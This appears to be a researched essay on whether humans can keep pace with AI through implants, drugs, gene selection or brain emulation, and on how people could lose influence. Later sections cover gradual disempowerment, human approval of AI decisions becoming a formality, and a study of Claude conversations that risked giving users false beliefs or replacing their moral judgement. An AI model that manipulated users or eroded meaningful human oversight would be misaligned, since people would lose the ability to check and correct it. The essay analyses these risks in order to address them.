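The two fastest implants date from 2023 and got roughly one word in four wrong, so Harrell's is the better system even though it is slower. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026), a round-up from late October, still included the two faster implants. Implants are far from matching ordinary conversation. Matching it would be a great achievement for people who can't speak, but healthy people can already converse without surgery. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, since they predict that his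 brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

The figure of 10 is rough. Zheng and Meister's list ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) puts speech at about 39 bits a second measured by the information in its sounds, and about 13 measured by the information in its words. Even 50 bits a second would be tiny compared with what computers exchange.

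Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which makes the implant that Willsey tested, so he has a commercial reason to object. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, even with only 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second. This shows how much the body does, but a person doesn't choose each of those positions separately. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, likewise told the New York Times that including the unconscious control of movement would give a much higher figure, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024).

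Angle accepts that people make decisions slowly. His better point is that a slow stream of decisions can still require a detailed recording. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to pick out the few bits that a patient means to send.

The most serious gap in the estimate is that nearly every measurement involves a person with an ordinary body doing an ordinary task. Jiang (2026) writes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and that only experiments can show how fast it is. Jiang doubts that it is many times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace. Chess offers some support for this, since even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining a hundred lines at once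 would give them an enormous advantage and require no movement.

### A faster channel or a better mind

An implant that speeds up communication with an AI would not make the AI's answers easier to understand. Suppose a mathematician wants an AI to explain one step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Asking a 20-word question aloud takes her about seven seconds. An implant ten times as fast would save her about six seconds, and she might then spend a week trying to understand the answer.

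Reading more of her brain could also reveal thoughts she hasn't chosen to share, since someone may prepare a word and decide against it, or feel irritated without wanting to say so. Jiang therefore distinguishes what a machine can decode from what a person has chosen to express. In Bashkansky's picture of life in 2027, she briefly thinks about tomorrow's lunch while making coffee, and an AI agent starts updating a chart for the occasion. That might be convenient for a chart, but if an AI acted on a passing thought about which patients should receive a scarce treatment, people would have less say than if they had to speak. Asking them to confirm every decision would protect them, but it would slow the system to the speed at which people make up their minds.

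Sending knowledge into the brain is harder still. According to Jiang, a pianist's skill can't simply be copied from one brain to another, because the pattern would have to fit the second person's hands, muscles, hearing and past experience. Electrical stimulation might speed up practice but wouldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain. No one has shown how to do it, and understanding a theorem means connecting it to many other things a person knows, which vary from person to person.

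Some evidence suggests that implants can improve a mental ability. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, which helps form memories, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated each patient's hippocampus with patterns recorded when that patient had remembered correctly, and scores rose by about 35%. The study was small, and many people with epilepsy have poor memories to begin with. Even so, the implants did more than send messages to a machine, and better memory would help with understanding.

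Ball's comparison with writing is the strongest argument that a machine could improve thought without speeding it up. Without writing, people could keep only a short chain of reasoning in mind. Writing let them record each step, reread it and build on it, although their brains worked no faster. An AI might extend understanding in a similar way by noticing which step a reader had lost and displaying it at the right moment. It could do much of this on a screen, but if it could also read her brain, it might detect her confusion before she noticed it herself.

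### Drugs and genes

Drugs already on sale have small effects on healthy people's mental abilities. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials of three stimulants. Methylphenidate, a treatment for attention disorders, improved scores on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, which keeps people awake, by 0.12. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those gains would be about three and two points. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. For comparison, an extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points.

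These drugs may even make hard thinking worse. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people the same three drugs or a placebo and asked them to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. There is no simple method for solving this problem, so it resembles research more than a test of reaction time does. People on the drugs worked longer and tried more combinations, but their solutions were slightly worse.

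Genes account for much of the difference in IQ between people, which is why some writers put more hope in them. Parents who use IVF can already have embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for a trait. The expected gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

gain = *i* · *r* · 15 / √2

Here *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and *i* is how far the best of several embryos is likely to lie above their average, in standard deviations. The formula includes √2 because siblings' scores differ less than strangers' do. With five embryos *i* is 1.16, and with ten it is 1.54.

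| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 4 points |
| 15% | 5 points | 6 points |
| 40% | 8 points | 10 points |

Published scores explain between 5% and 15% of the variation, so the last row describes a much better test than any now available. Real gains would be smaller because the scores partly reflect the homes people grew up in, which siblings share, and because many couples have fewer than five healthy embryos to choose from. Ten points would matter to a child, but ordinary siblings can differ by more than that and still usually understand each other's work.

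Embryo selection cannot help living adults. A child conceived today would not begin independent research until the 2050s, by which time AI would have had almost 30 more years to improve. The philosopher David Pearce, who favours genetic enhancement, expects gains across generations to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce puts his hopes in adults who edit their own genes. He predicts that people will use AI to redesign their genes, become more intelligent and then redesign them again. He concludes that "biological humanity won't just be the spectator" of growing machine intelligence but will drive it.

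One of Pearce's own examples shows how difficult genetic enhancement would be. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene, and the mice learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person might offset this by altering a second gene that dulls pain, and he admits that the complications would soon multiply. Human intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Many of them probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them at 50 might do nothing. A doctor would also have to deliver the changes to billions of cells.

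Pearce also concedes that proper trials would take decades, and he expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves instead. That would give people some very risky treatments and little reliable evidence about which ones worked. His claim that people would be in charge, made in about 2012, also depends on AI remaining a narrow tool. If AI understood the genes, designed the changes and predicted the side effects, the person receiving them would resemble a patient who chooses radiotherapy on a doctor's advice.

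### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would remove the limit on thinking speed. If software could do everything a person's brain does, a faster computer could run it faster. Suppose again that AI makes enough discoveries each year to fill ten years of human study. An emulated person running at ten times normal speed could follow all of them.

To emulate a brain, someone must first preserve it in enough detail, then scan it, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a computer. The usual way to scan a brain is to cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a sheet of paper, which destroys it, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

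In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, the largest complete brain map at the time. It contains about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections, and correcting it took about 33 person-years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. At the same rate, correcting a human map would take about 20 million person-years, so AI would have to do almost all of the work.

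Scanning presents a similar problem. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about the size of a grain of sand. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph it and produced 1,600 terabytes of data. A human brain is about 1.2 million times as large. Scanning one in ten years at that speed would require about 300,000 microscopes and some two billion terabytes of storage. Faster microscopes would reduce the number needed. Engineers have achieved speedups this large in other technologies, such as DNA sequencing, but not yet in brain scanning.

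Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring might not be enough to emulate it. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet simulated everything the worm does, even though it has only 302 neurons. The wiring shows which neurons connect, but not reliably how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the brain change its effect from moment to moment. More encouragingly, in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fruit-fly map to build a simple model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. A person's memories and character probably depend on finer details than a wiring map records, and nobody knows exactly which details a scan would need to capture.

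Running the model may be the easiest step. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would take about 50 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. If each of the roughly 100 trillion connections is active a few times a second, today's largest supercomputers could run the model in real time. They would not be nearly powerful enough if the model had to include the chemistry inside each cell.

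People also disagree about whether a brain emulation would be the same person who was scanned. Suppose a woman's emulation wakes up with her memories and asks for her husband. If her identity consists of her memories, character and ways of thinking, then she has survived. But a company could start two copies from the same scan. They would soon have different experiences, and they could not both be the same woman. If the scan had left her brain unharmed, she would still be in the laboratory, and few people would tell her that she could safely die because the copy would carry on.

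The philosopher Derek Parfit thought cases like this show that identity matters less than people suppose. On his view, she has most of what is worth wanting in survival if someone in the future continues her memories and plans in the right way, even if that person is not strictly her. But in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 54% leaned towards seeing uploading as death and 27% towards seeing it as survival. Pearce objects for another reason, which is that he thinks digital computers have no experiences at all, so the copy could talk about its husband without feeling anything. Nobody has a test that could settle this, and the copy's own assurance would not, because the software would produce the same assurance either way.

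### Catching up later

AI is improving much faster than any of these technologies. No speech implant has beaten the speeds reached in 2023, although accuracy has risen a great deal. The best AI agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The two measures are not comparable, but the reasons for AI's faster progress will last. A company can train a new model in months and copy it to every customer the same day. Surgeons have to fit implants one patient at a time, and researchers then need years to find out whether the implants are safe. People are therefore very unlikely to keep up with AI while it is overtaking them. Zheng and Meister describe people as far too slow for a world built for faster machines.

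The usual reply is that a superintelligence could do this engineering for people. It could design the microscopes, work out which details of the brain matter and find safer ways of changing an adult's neurons. People who no longer aged could wait a century for the results, which makes the slow pace of today's research much less important. But people would then depend on machines for the abilities meant to help them keep up, and could get those abilities only if the machines, or whoever controlled the machines, agreed.

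AI could also keep improving while people enhanced themselves. A computer that could run an emulated person at ten times normal speed could also run an AI designed for research, which would probably do better research than a copy of a brain that evolved to find food and raise children. Enhanced people might therefore understand far more of what AIs discovered, but rarely discover it first.

The value of enhancing someone's abilities depends partly on whether the person does the understanding. Suppose Maria, a biologist, wants to know why people age because her mother died of cancer. If an implant supplied the right answer whenever someone asked her a question, she might understand ageing no better than an actor being fed lines through an earpiece. If she instead improved her memory and reasoning gradually over 50 years, until she could follow a theory of ageing and find a mistake in it, she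 would be taking part in the science herself. In many cases between these two, it would be hard to say whether Maria or the machine attached to her was doing the thinking.

Pearce describes the future he expects as metamorphosis rather than replacement. If Maria chose each change, could stop whenever she liked and remembered why she had begun, the metamorphosis would be much like growing up. But Pearce also wants people to redesign their moods and motives. A later Maria might understand ageing completely and no longer care about it, or about her mother. This successor would be taking part in science, which might satisfy someone who only wanted humanity's successors to understand the universe, but not the original Maria, who wanted to understand it herself. She would do better to have the AI explain as much as it could to the brain she has, and to change that brain only as much as she needed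 to understand the rest.

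## What people want, and what a real say would require

Full participation includes having a say in how discoveries are used, and few discoveries would affect people more than a treatment for ageing. In surveys, many people say they don't want a very long life, and workers often want to share tasks with AI instead of handing them over. But people might not get what they want, because they could lose their influence even if they can still vote.

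### How long people want to live

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone that spring, asking whether they would want medical treatments that slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no, although 68% thought most other people would. About half (51%) expected the treatments to be bad for society, and 41% expected them to be good.

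The interviewers also asked people how long they would ideally live. The median answer was 90, about 11 years more than American life expectancy at the time, and only 9% wanted to live past 100. Belief in God and attendance at services were at most weakly related to people's views of radical life extension, even though Pope Benedict XVI had warned in 2010 that endless life on Earth "would be no paradise".

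More than half of the people in Pew's survey had never heard of radical life extension. Pew also didn't promise them good health, so anyone who pictured 30 extra years in a nursing home had good reason to refuse. Yonatan Donner and colleagues tested the effect of promising good health in a survey of Americans published in 2016. About 74% wanted to live to 120 or longer if good health was guaranteed, compared with about 57% without the guarantee. Even 57% is far above Pew's 38%, so the sample and the wording probably mattered about as much as health did.

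People may also want longer lives as they get older. In the Pew survey, 19% of younger adults wanted to live to 78 or less, compared with 6% of people aged 65 and over. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because many of the older group were already past 78. But a 25-year-old who says she wants to live to 85 could still want treatment to extend her life when she is 84.

These surveys are poor forecasts of what people would do, because they record first reactions to a life nobody has lived. Most people would decide at 70 whether to accept a treatment that restored their strength, and some years later whether to have it again, rather than decide at 40 whether to live to 120. The surveys do show that many people might refuse treatment, but that is no reason to deny it to those who want it.

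### How much control people want to keep

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about tasks in their own jobs and 52 AI experts about what AI could do. The workers rated each task on a five-point scale, where one end meant AI would do it alone and the other meant a person would be needed throughout. They welcomed automation for about 46% of the tasks. In about 45% of occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership between workers and AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

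AI agents were much weaker in early 2025, so workers may have changed their minds since, in either direction. We also can't tell from the answers how much workers want control itself and how much they want to keep earning a wage. For example, a translator who wants to check every sentence might be happy to stop if her income were secure.

People may also leave more decisions to AI in practice than they say they would in surveys. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some severe cases, users asked the AI for every word of their romantic messages and apparently sent them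 unchanged.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. But some who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers, two of whom list Anthropic as their employer, usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation, so they measured the potential for harm more than actual harm. Their results still suggest that user satisfaction is weak evidence that people have kept control.

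### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever seized power or disobeyed an instruction. Governments and companies serve people partly because citizens vote and customers choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work, which the researchers think may matter even more. Companies need workers to make their products, and need those workers' wages to sell them. Pay for work accounts for about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

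Suppose a finance minister gets most of her revenue from 30 million workers. She has to listen to them because a strike would cut off that money. If AI does nearly all the work, she might get the same revenue from five companies that run it. The 30 million people can still vote against her, but they have no work to withhold, and the five companies can threaten to leave.

Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* makes a similar case about force. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to cooperate, but autonomous weapons could replace both. The title refers to James Madison's doubt that written limits on power would be enough to restrain it. Ball now leads a team at OpenAI that studies such questions.

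This outcome could come about even if no one wants it. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor that leaves decisions to AI, and countries face similar pressure from military rivals. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, fewer train for it, which makes the change harder to undo.

If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live well, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary fixes, because companies and countries would gain by evading them, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

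The closest real example is the rentier state, which relies more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes from its citizens. Saudi Arabia's government spends much of its oil money on its citizens but gives them little political power, which makes the country an example of people living comfortably without a say. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to group it with Venezuela and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty because their governments have little incentive to look after them. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This supports the paper's main proposal to tax AI use before governments stop needing their citizens.

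### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but leave out how alarm at one loss might make people organise to prevent another. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey from earlier that year in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. People are already resisting AI, although they may be objecting more to higher electricity bills than to a loss of political power.

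*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and respond to it, possibly with AI's help. It also argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-designed AI could be a grave mistake, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. If an AI carried out voters' wishes more faithfully than their politicians did, voters might gain control by using it.

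These replies are strongest while people can still change course. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he can't set the rates, so formal power can outlast real power. But earlier kings noticed they were losing that power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded. Powerful groups usually fight when they can see what they are losing, so Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is most plausible where each step makes life more comfortable and no single step seems worth a fight.

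### Votes, reversals and a share of the income

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human influence as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules AI operates under. By this definition, people could keep all their current voting rights and still lose their influence.

Voters can reverse a decision only if a workable alternative still exists. Suppose a country lets AI run its hospitals and trains no doctors for 30 years. Voters could then order the AI switched off, but the government would refuse because patients would die. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this kind of trap, in which people keep formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge AI. A country could avoid it by continuing to train doctors and regularly running some wards without AI, much as hospitals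 test their emergency generators. That would be expensive, and if the AI were much better than the doctors, patients on those wards would get worse care.

Owning a share of AI would give people an income without wages, but it might give them no control. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, but residents do not control the money as shareholders would. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

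Individual shares with voting rights would be harder to take away, though someone with one share in a million has little influence over a company. Shares also depend on courts that enforce property rights. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on AI dividends would have nothing to bargain with if she lost them. Ownership would therefore help most if voters could still remove their government.

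### Discoveries that people can read

People also need to understand what they are deciding about. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter warns that AI may express its discoveries in concepts that people don't have, or in a form that suits other AIs. He is concerned more with what AI systems produce than with how they work inside. A discovery that laboratories, doctors and regulators couldn't interpret might sit unused in a database. Carter proposes a "translation layer" between human and machine science, made up of new archives for AI findings and AI systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them.

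People can sometimes use discoveries that nobody can interpret, so Carter goes too far when he says they can't. Millions of people take metformin, his own example, even though scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Regulators could approve a treatment for ageing that was just as poorly understood if they could read the evidence that it was safe and effective, such as who took it, for how long and what went wrong. They would need an explanation mainly to judge harms that a trial was too short to reveal.

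An explanation from an AI could also be clear but wrong. Regulators could test it by asking biologists to use it to predict the results of experiments they hadn't seen. If the biologists predicted no better with the explanation than without it, they would have learned little from it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas faced a similar test when they had to solve new puzzles.

Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* points out that scientists produce findings and decide together which ones count as knowledge. AI systems that made discoveries and checked them among themselves could leave scientists out of both jobs. Scientists could still choose which problems matter, but their choices would have an effect only if the people running the AI acted on them.

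### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 medical decisions a year and 50 of them are bad. A committee that understood the subject might catch 40 of the 50. A committee that couldn't tell good advice from bad and rejected 50 at random would, on average, stop two or three bad ones and 47 or 48 good ones. Patients would be better off if that committee approved everything, and its members would probably notice this and start doing so. Their approval would be a formality, even if the law gave them full power to refuse.

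Better AI makes this more likely. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, committee members get almost no practice at finding mistakes, and every refusal looks like obstruction. An organisation could test them by secretly adding bad proposals, as airport software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The test would cover only the kinds of mistake somebody had thought of, but failing it would show that the committee was providing no protection.

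The committee could ask a second AI to criticise the first. The members might then be able to judge a specific disagreement without understanding everything behind it. This would fail if both systems made the same mistake, which is likely if the same company trained them on the same data.

Some decisions depend less on expertise. If one treatment adds 40 years of life but kills one patient in 100, and another adds ten years and kills nobody, a patient can choose between them without knowing any biology. Voters can likewise decide whether the oldest or the poorest people should get a scarce treatment first. People could therefore keep a real say over aims long after they could no longer judge methods. But they would have to trust the AI's account of the options, so they would still need some way to check the death rates it gave them.

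### The dispute of November 2026

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources and public remarks by Amodei, who runs the company. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

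Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy and wrote that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if AI made better decisions. He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view is "mixed". He thinks such automation will save many lives, but that people may want to limit how independently AI builds its successors. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

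Amodei's rivals had already spoken out against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said earlier that month that if curing cancer means losing all control over the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

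In public, all three men oppose letting AI govern. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Amodei has a point, but it also applies to Anthropic, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market launch, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and each version speeds up work on the next.

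Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful at the extremes but unclear in between. An AI that designs a drug is completing a task. If it also chooses which diseases to study, which patients enter the trial and who gets the first doses, many people would call those decisions political, although each could also be listed as a task. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes how competition could push business owners to "take their hands off the wheel" until people no longer directed the economy. A company could contribute to this outcome while keeping its promise not to let AI govern.

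*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all. Elected governments could already forbid it, so their inaction is a kind of decision to allow it. But this is a weak form of consent, because few voters have ever had a direct choice, and they will have less choice once their economies depend on the technology.

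Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He thinks people already know many of the right principles and now need institutions, especially international ones, to apply them (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

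The Pope's rule is clearer than Amodei's because it specifies the decisions that matter most, but it is harder to apply when there is no time to ask anyone. If a car has to brake within half a second, nobody can approve the decision first, so people have to oversee it by setting rules in advance and investigating accidents afterwards. Decisions about who receives a treatment for ageing would rarely be so urgent.

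### Who would live longer first

People who die before they can get a treatment have no say in anything that follows. In the Pew survey, 79% of Americans thought everyone should be able to get life-extending treatments, but 66% expected only the wealthy to have them.

The history of HIV drugs gives some reason for both hope and worry. In 2000, a year of combination treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient. The Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year in 2001, and prices later fell below $100. About three-quarters of people with HIV now take such drugs. But effective combinations had existed since 1996, and millions of people, most of them in Africa, died before the drugs reached them.

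A similar delay would be just as deadly with a treatment for ageing. About a quarter of 70-year-old Americans die within ten years, so if the price took ten years to fall, about a quarter of the 70-year-olds who had to wait would die before they could afford it.

The cost would depend heavily on the kind of treatment. Pills are cheap to copy once their patents expire or companies license them, and rapamycin and metformin are already off-patent. A gene therapy for sickle-cell disease that American regulators approved in 2023 costs about $2.2 million, partly because technicians have to alter each patient's own cells. A treatment for ageing tailored to each person might stay expensive for much longer, unless AI also made it easier to manufacture.

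Governments now have a financial reason to pay for life-extending treatments, because healthy people can work longer and need less care. If AI did most of the work, only the saving on care would remain. This applies Kulveit and colleagues' argument to medicine, and it suggests voters should secure a right to treatment while governments still need their labour.

Another danger is that whoever controlled the supply of treatments could threaten to withhold them from people who protested or voted the wrong way. De Grey's plan requires doctors to repair the body repeatedly, so a patient who missed a round would start to age. A legal right to treatment would help, as would several independent suppliers and treatments that patients could store at home.

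### Leaders and owners who never make way

Long lives could also leave the same people in charge for centuries. US Supreme Court justices serve for life. If all nine had the death rate of a 30-year-old American, 0.13% a year, one would die about every 85 years. Fixed terms would solve this without denying anyone treatment, but politicians who benefited from long careers might refuse to set similar limits for themselves.

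The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime nearly always survived. But death does end the dictator's own rule, and rivals who know that a dictator is old may wait instead of starting a war. They would have less reason to wait if the dictator might live another 800 years.

Wealth raises a similar worry. A few owners could earn higher returns than everyone else for centuries and never divide their fortunes among heirs. A fortune that grows 3% a year after inflation more than triples in 40 years and becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. The owner's share of the economy increases only if the fortune grows faster than the economy does. Inheritance taxes would rarely apply, but taxes on wealth could limit this concentration of wealth.

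Some evidence suggests that newcomers to a scientific field benefit when its leaders go. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied fields in which a leading life scientist had died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, while outsiders published more. Leaders who never aged might hold back new ideas for much longer, unless they retired or moved to other subjects.

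Young people would also have few votes. If everyone had the death rate of a 30-year-old and births only replaced deaths, about 6% of the population would be under 50, compared with nearly two-thirds of Americans today. A 200-year-old with a young body and centuries ahead of her might care more about the distant future than today's voters do. But people born into that society would find most rules already set and most property and senior jobs already taken, and would need the older majority's agreement to change that.
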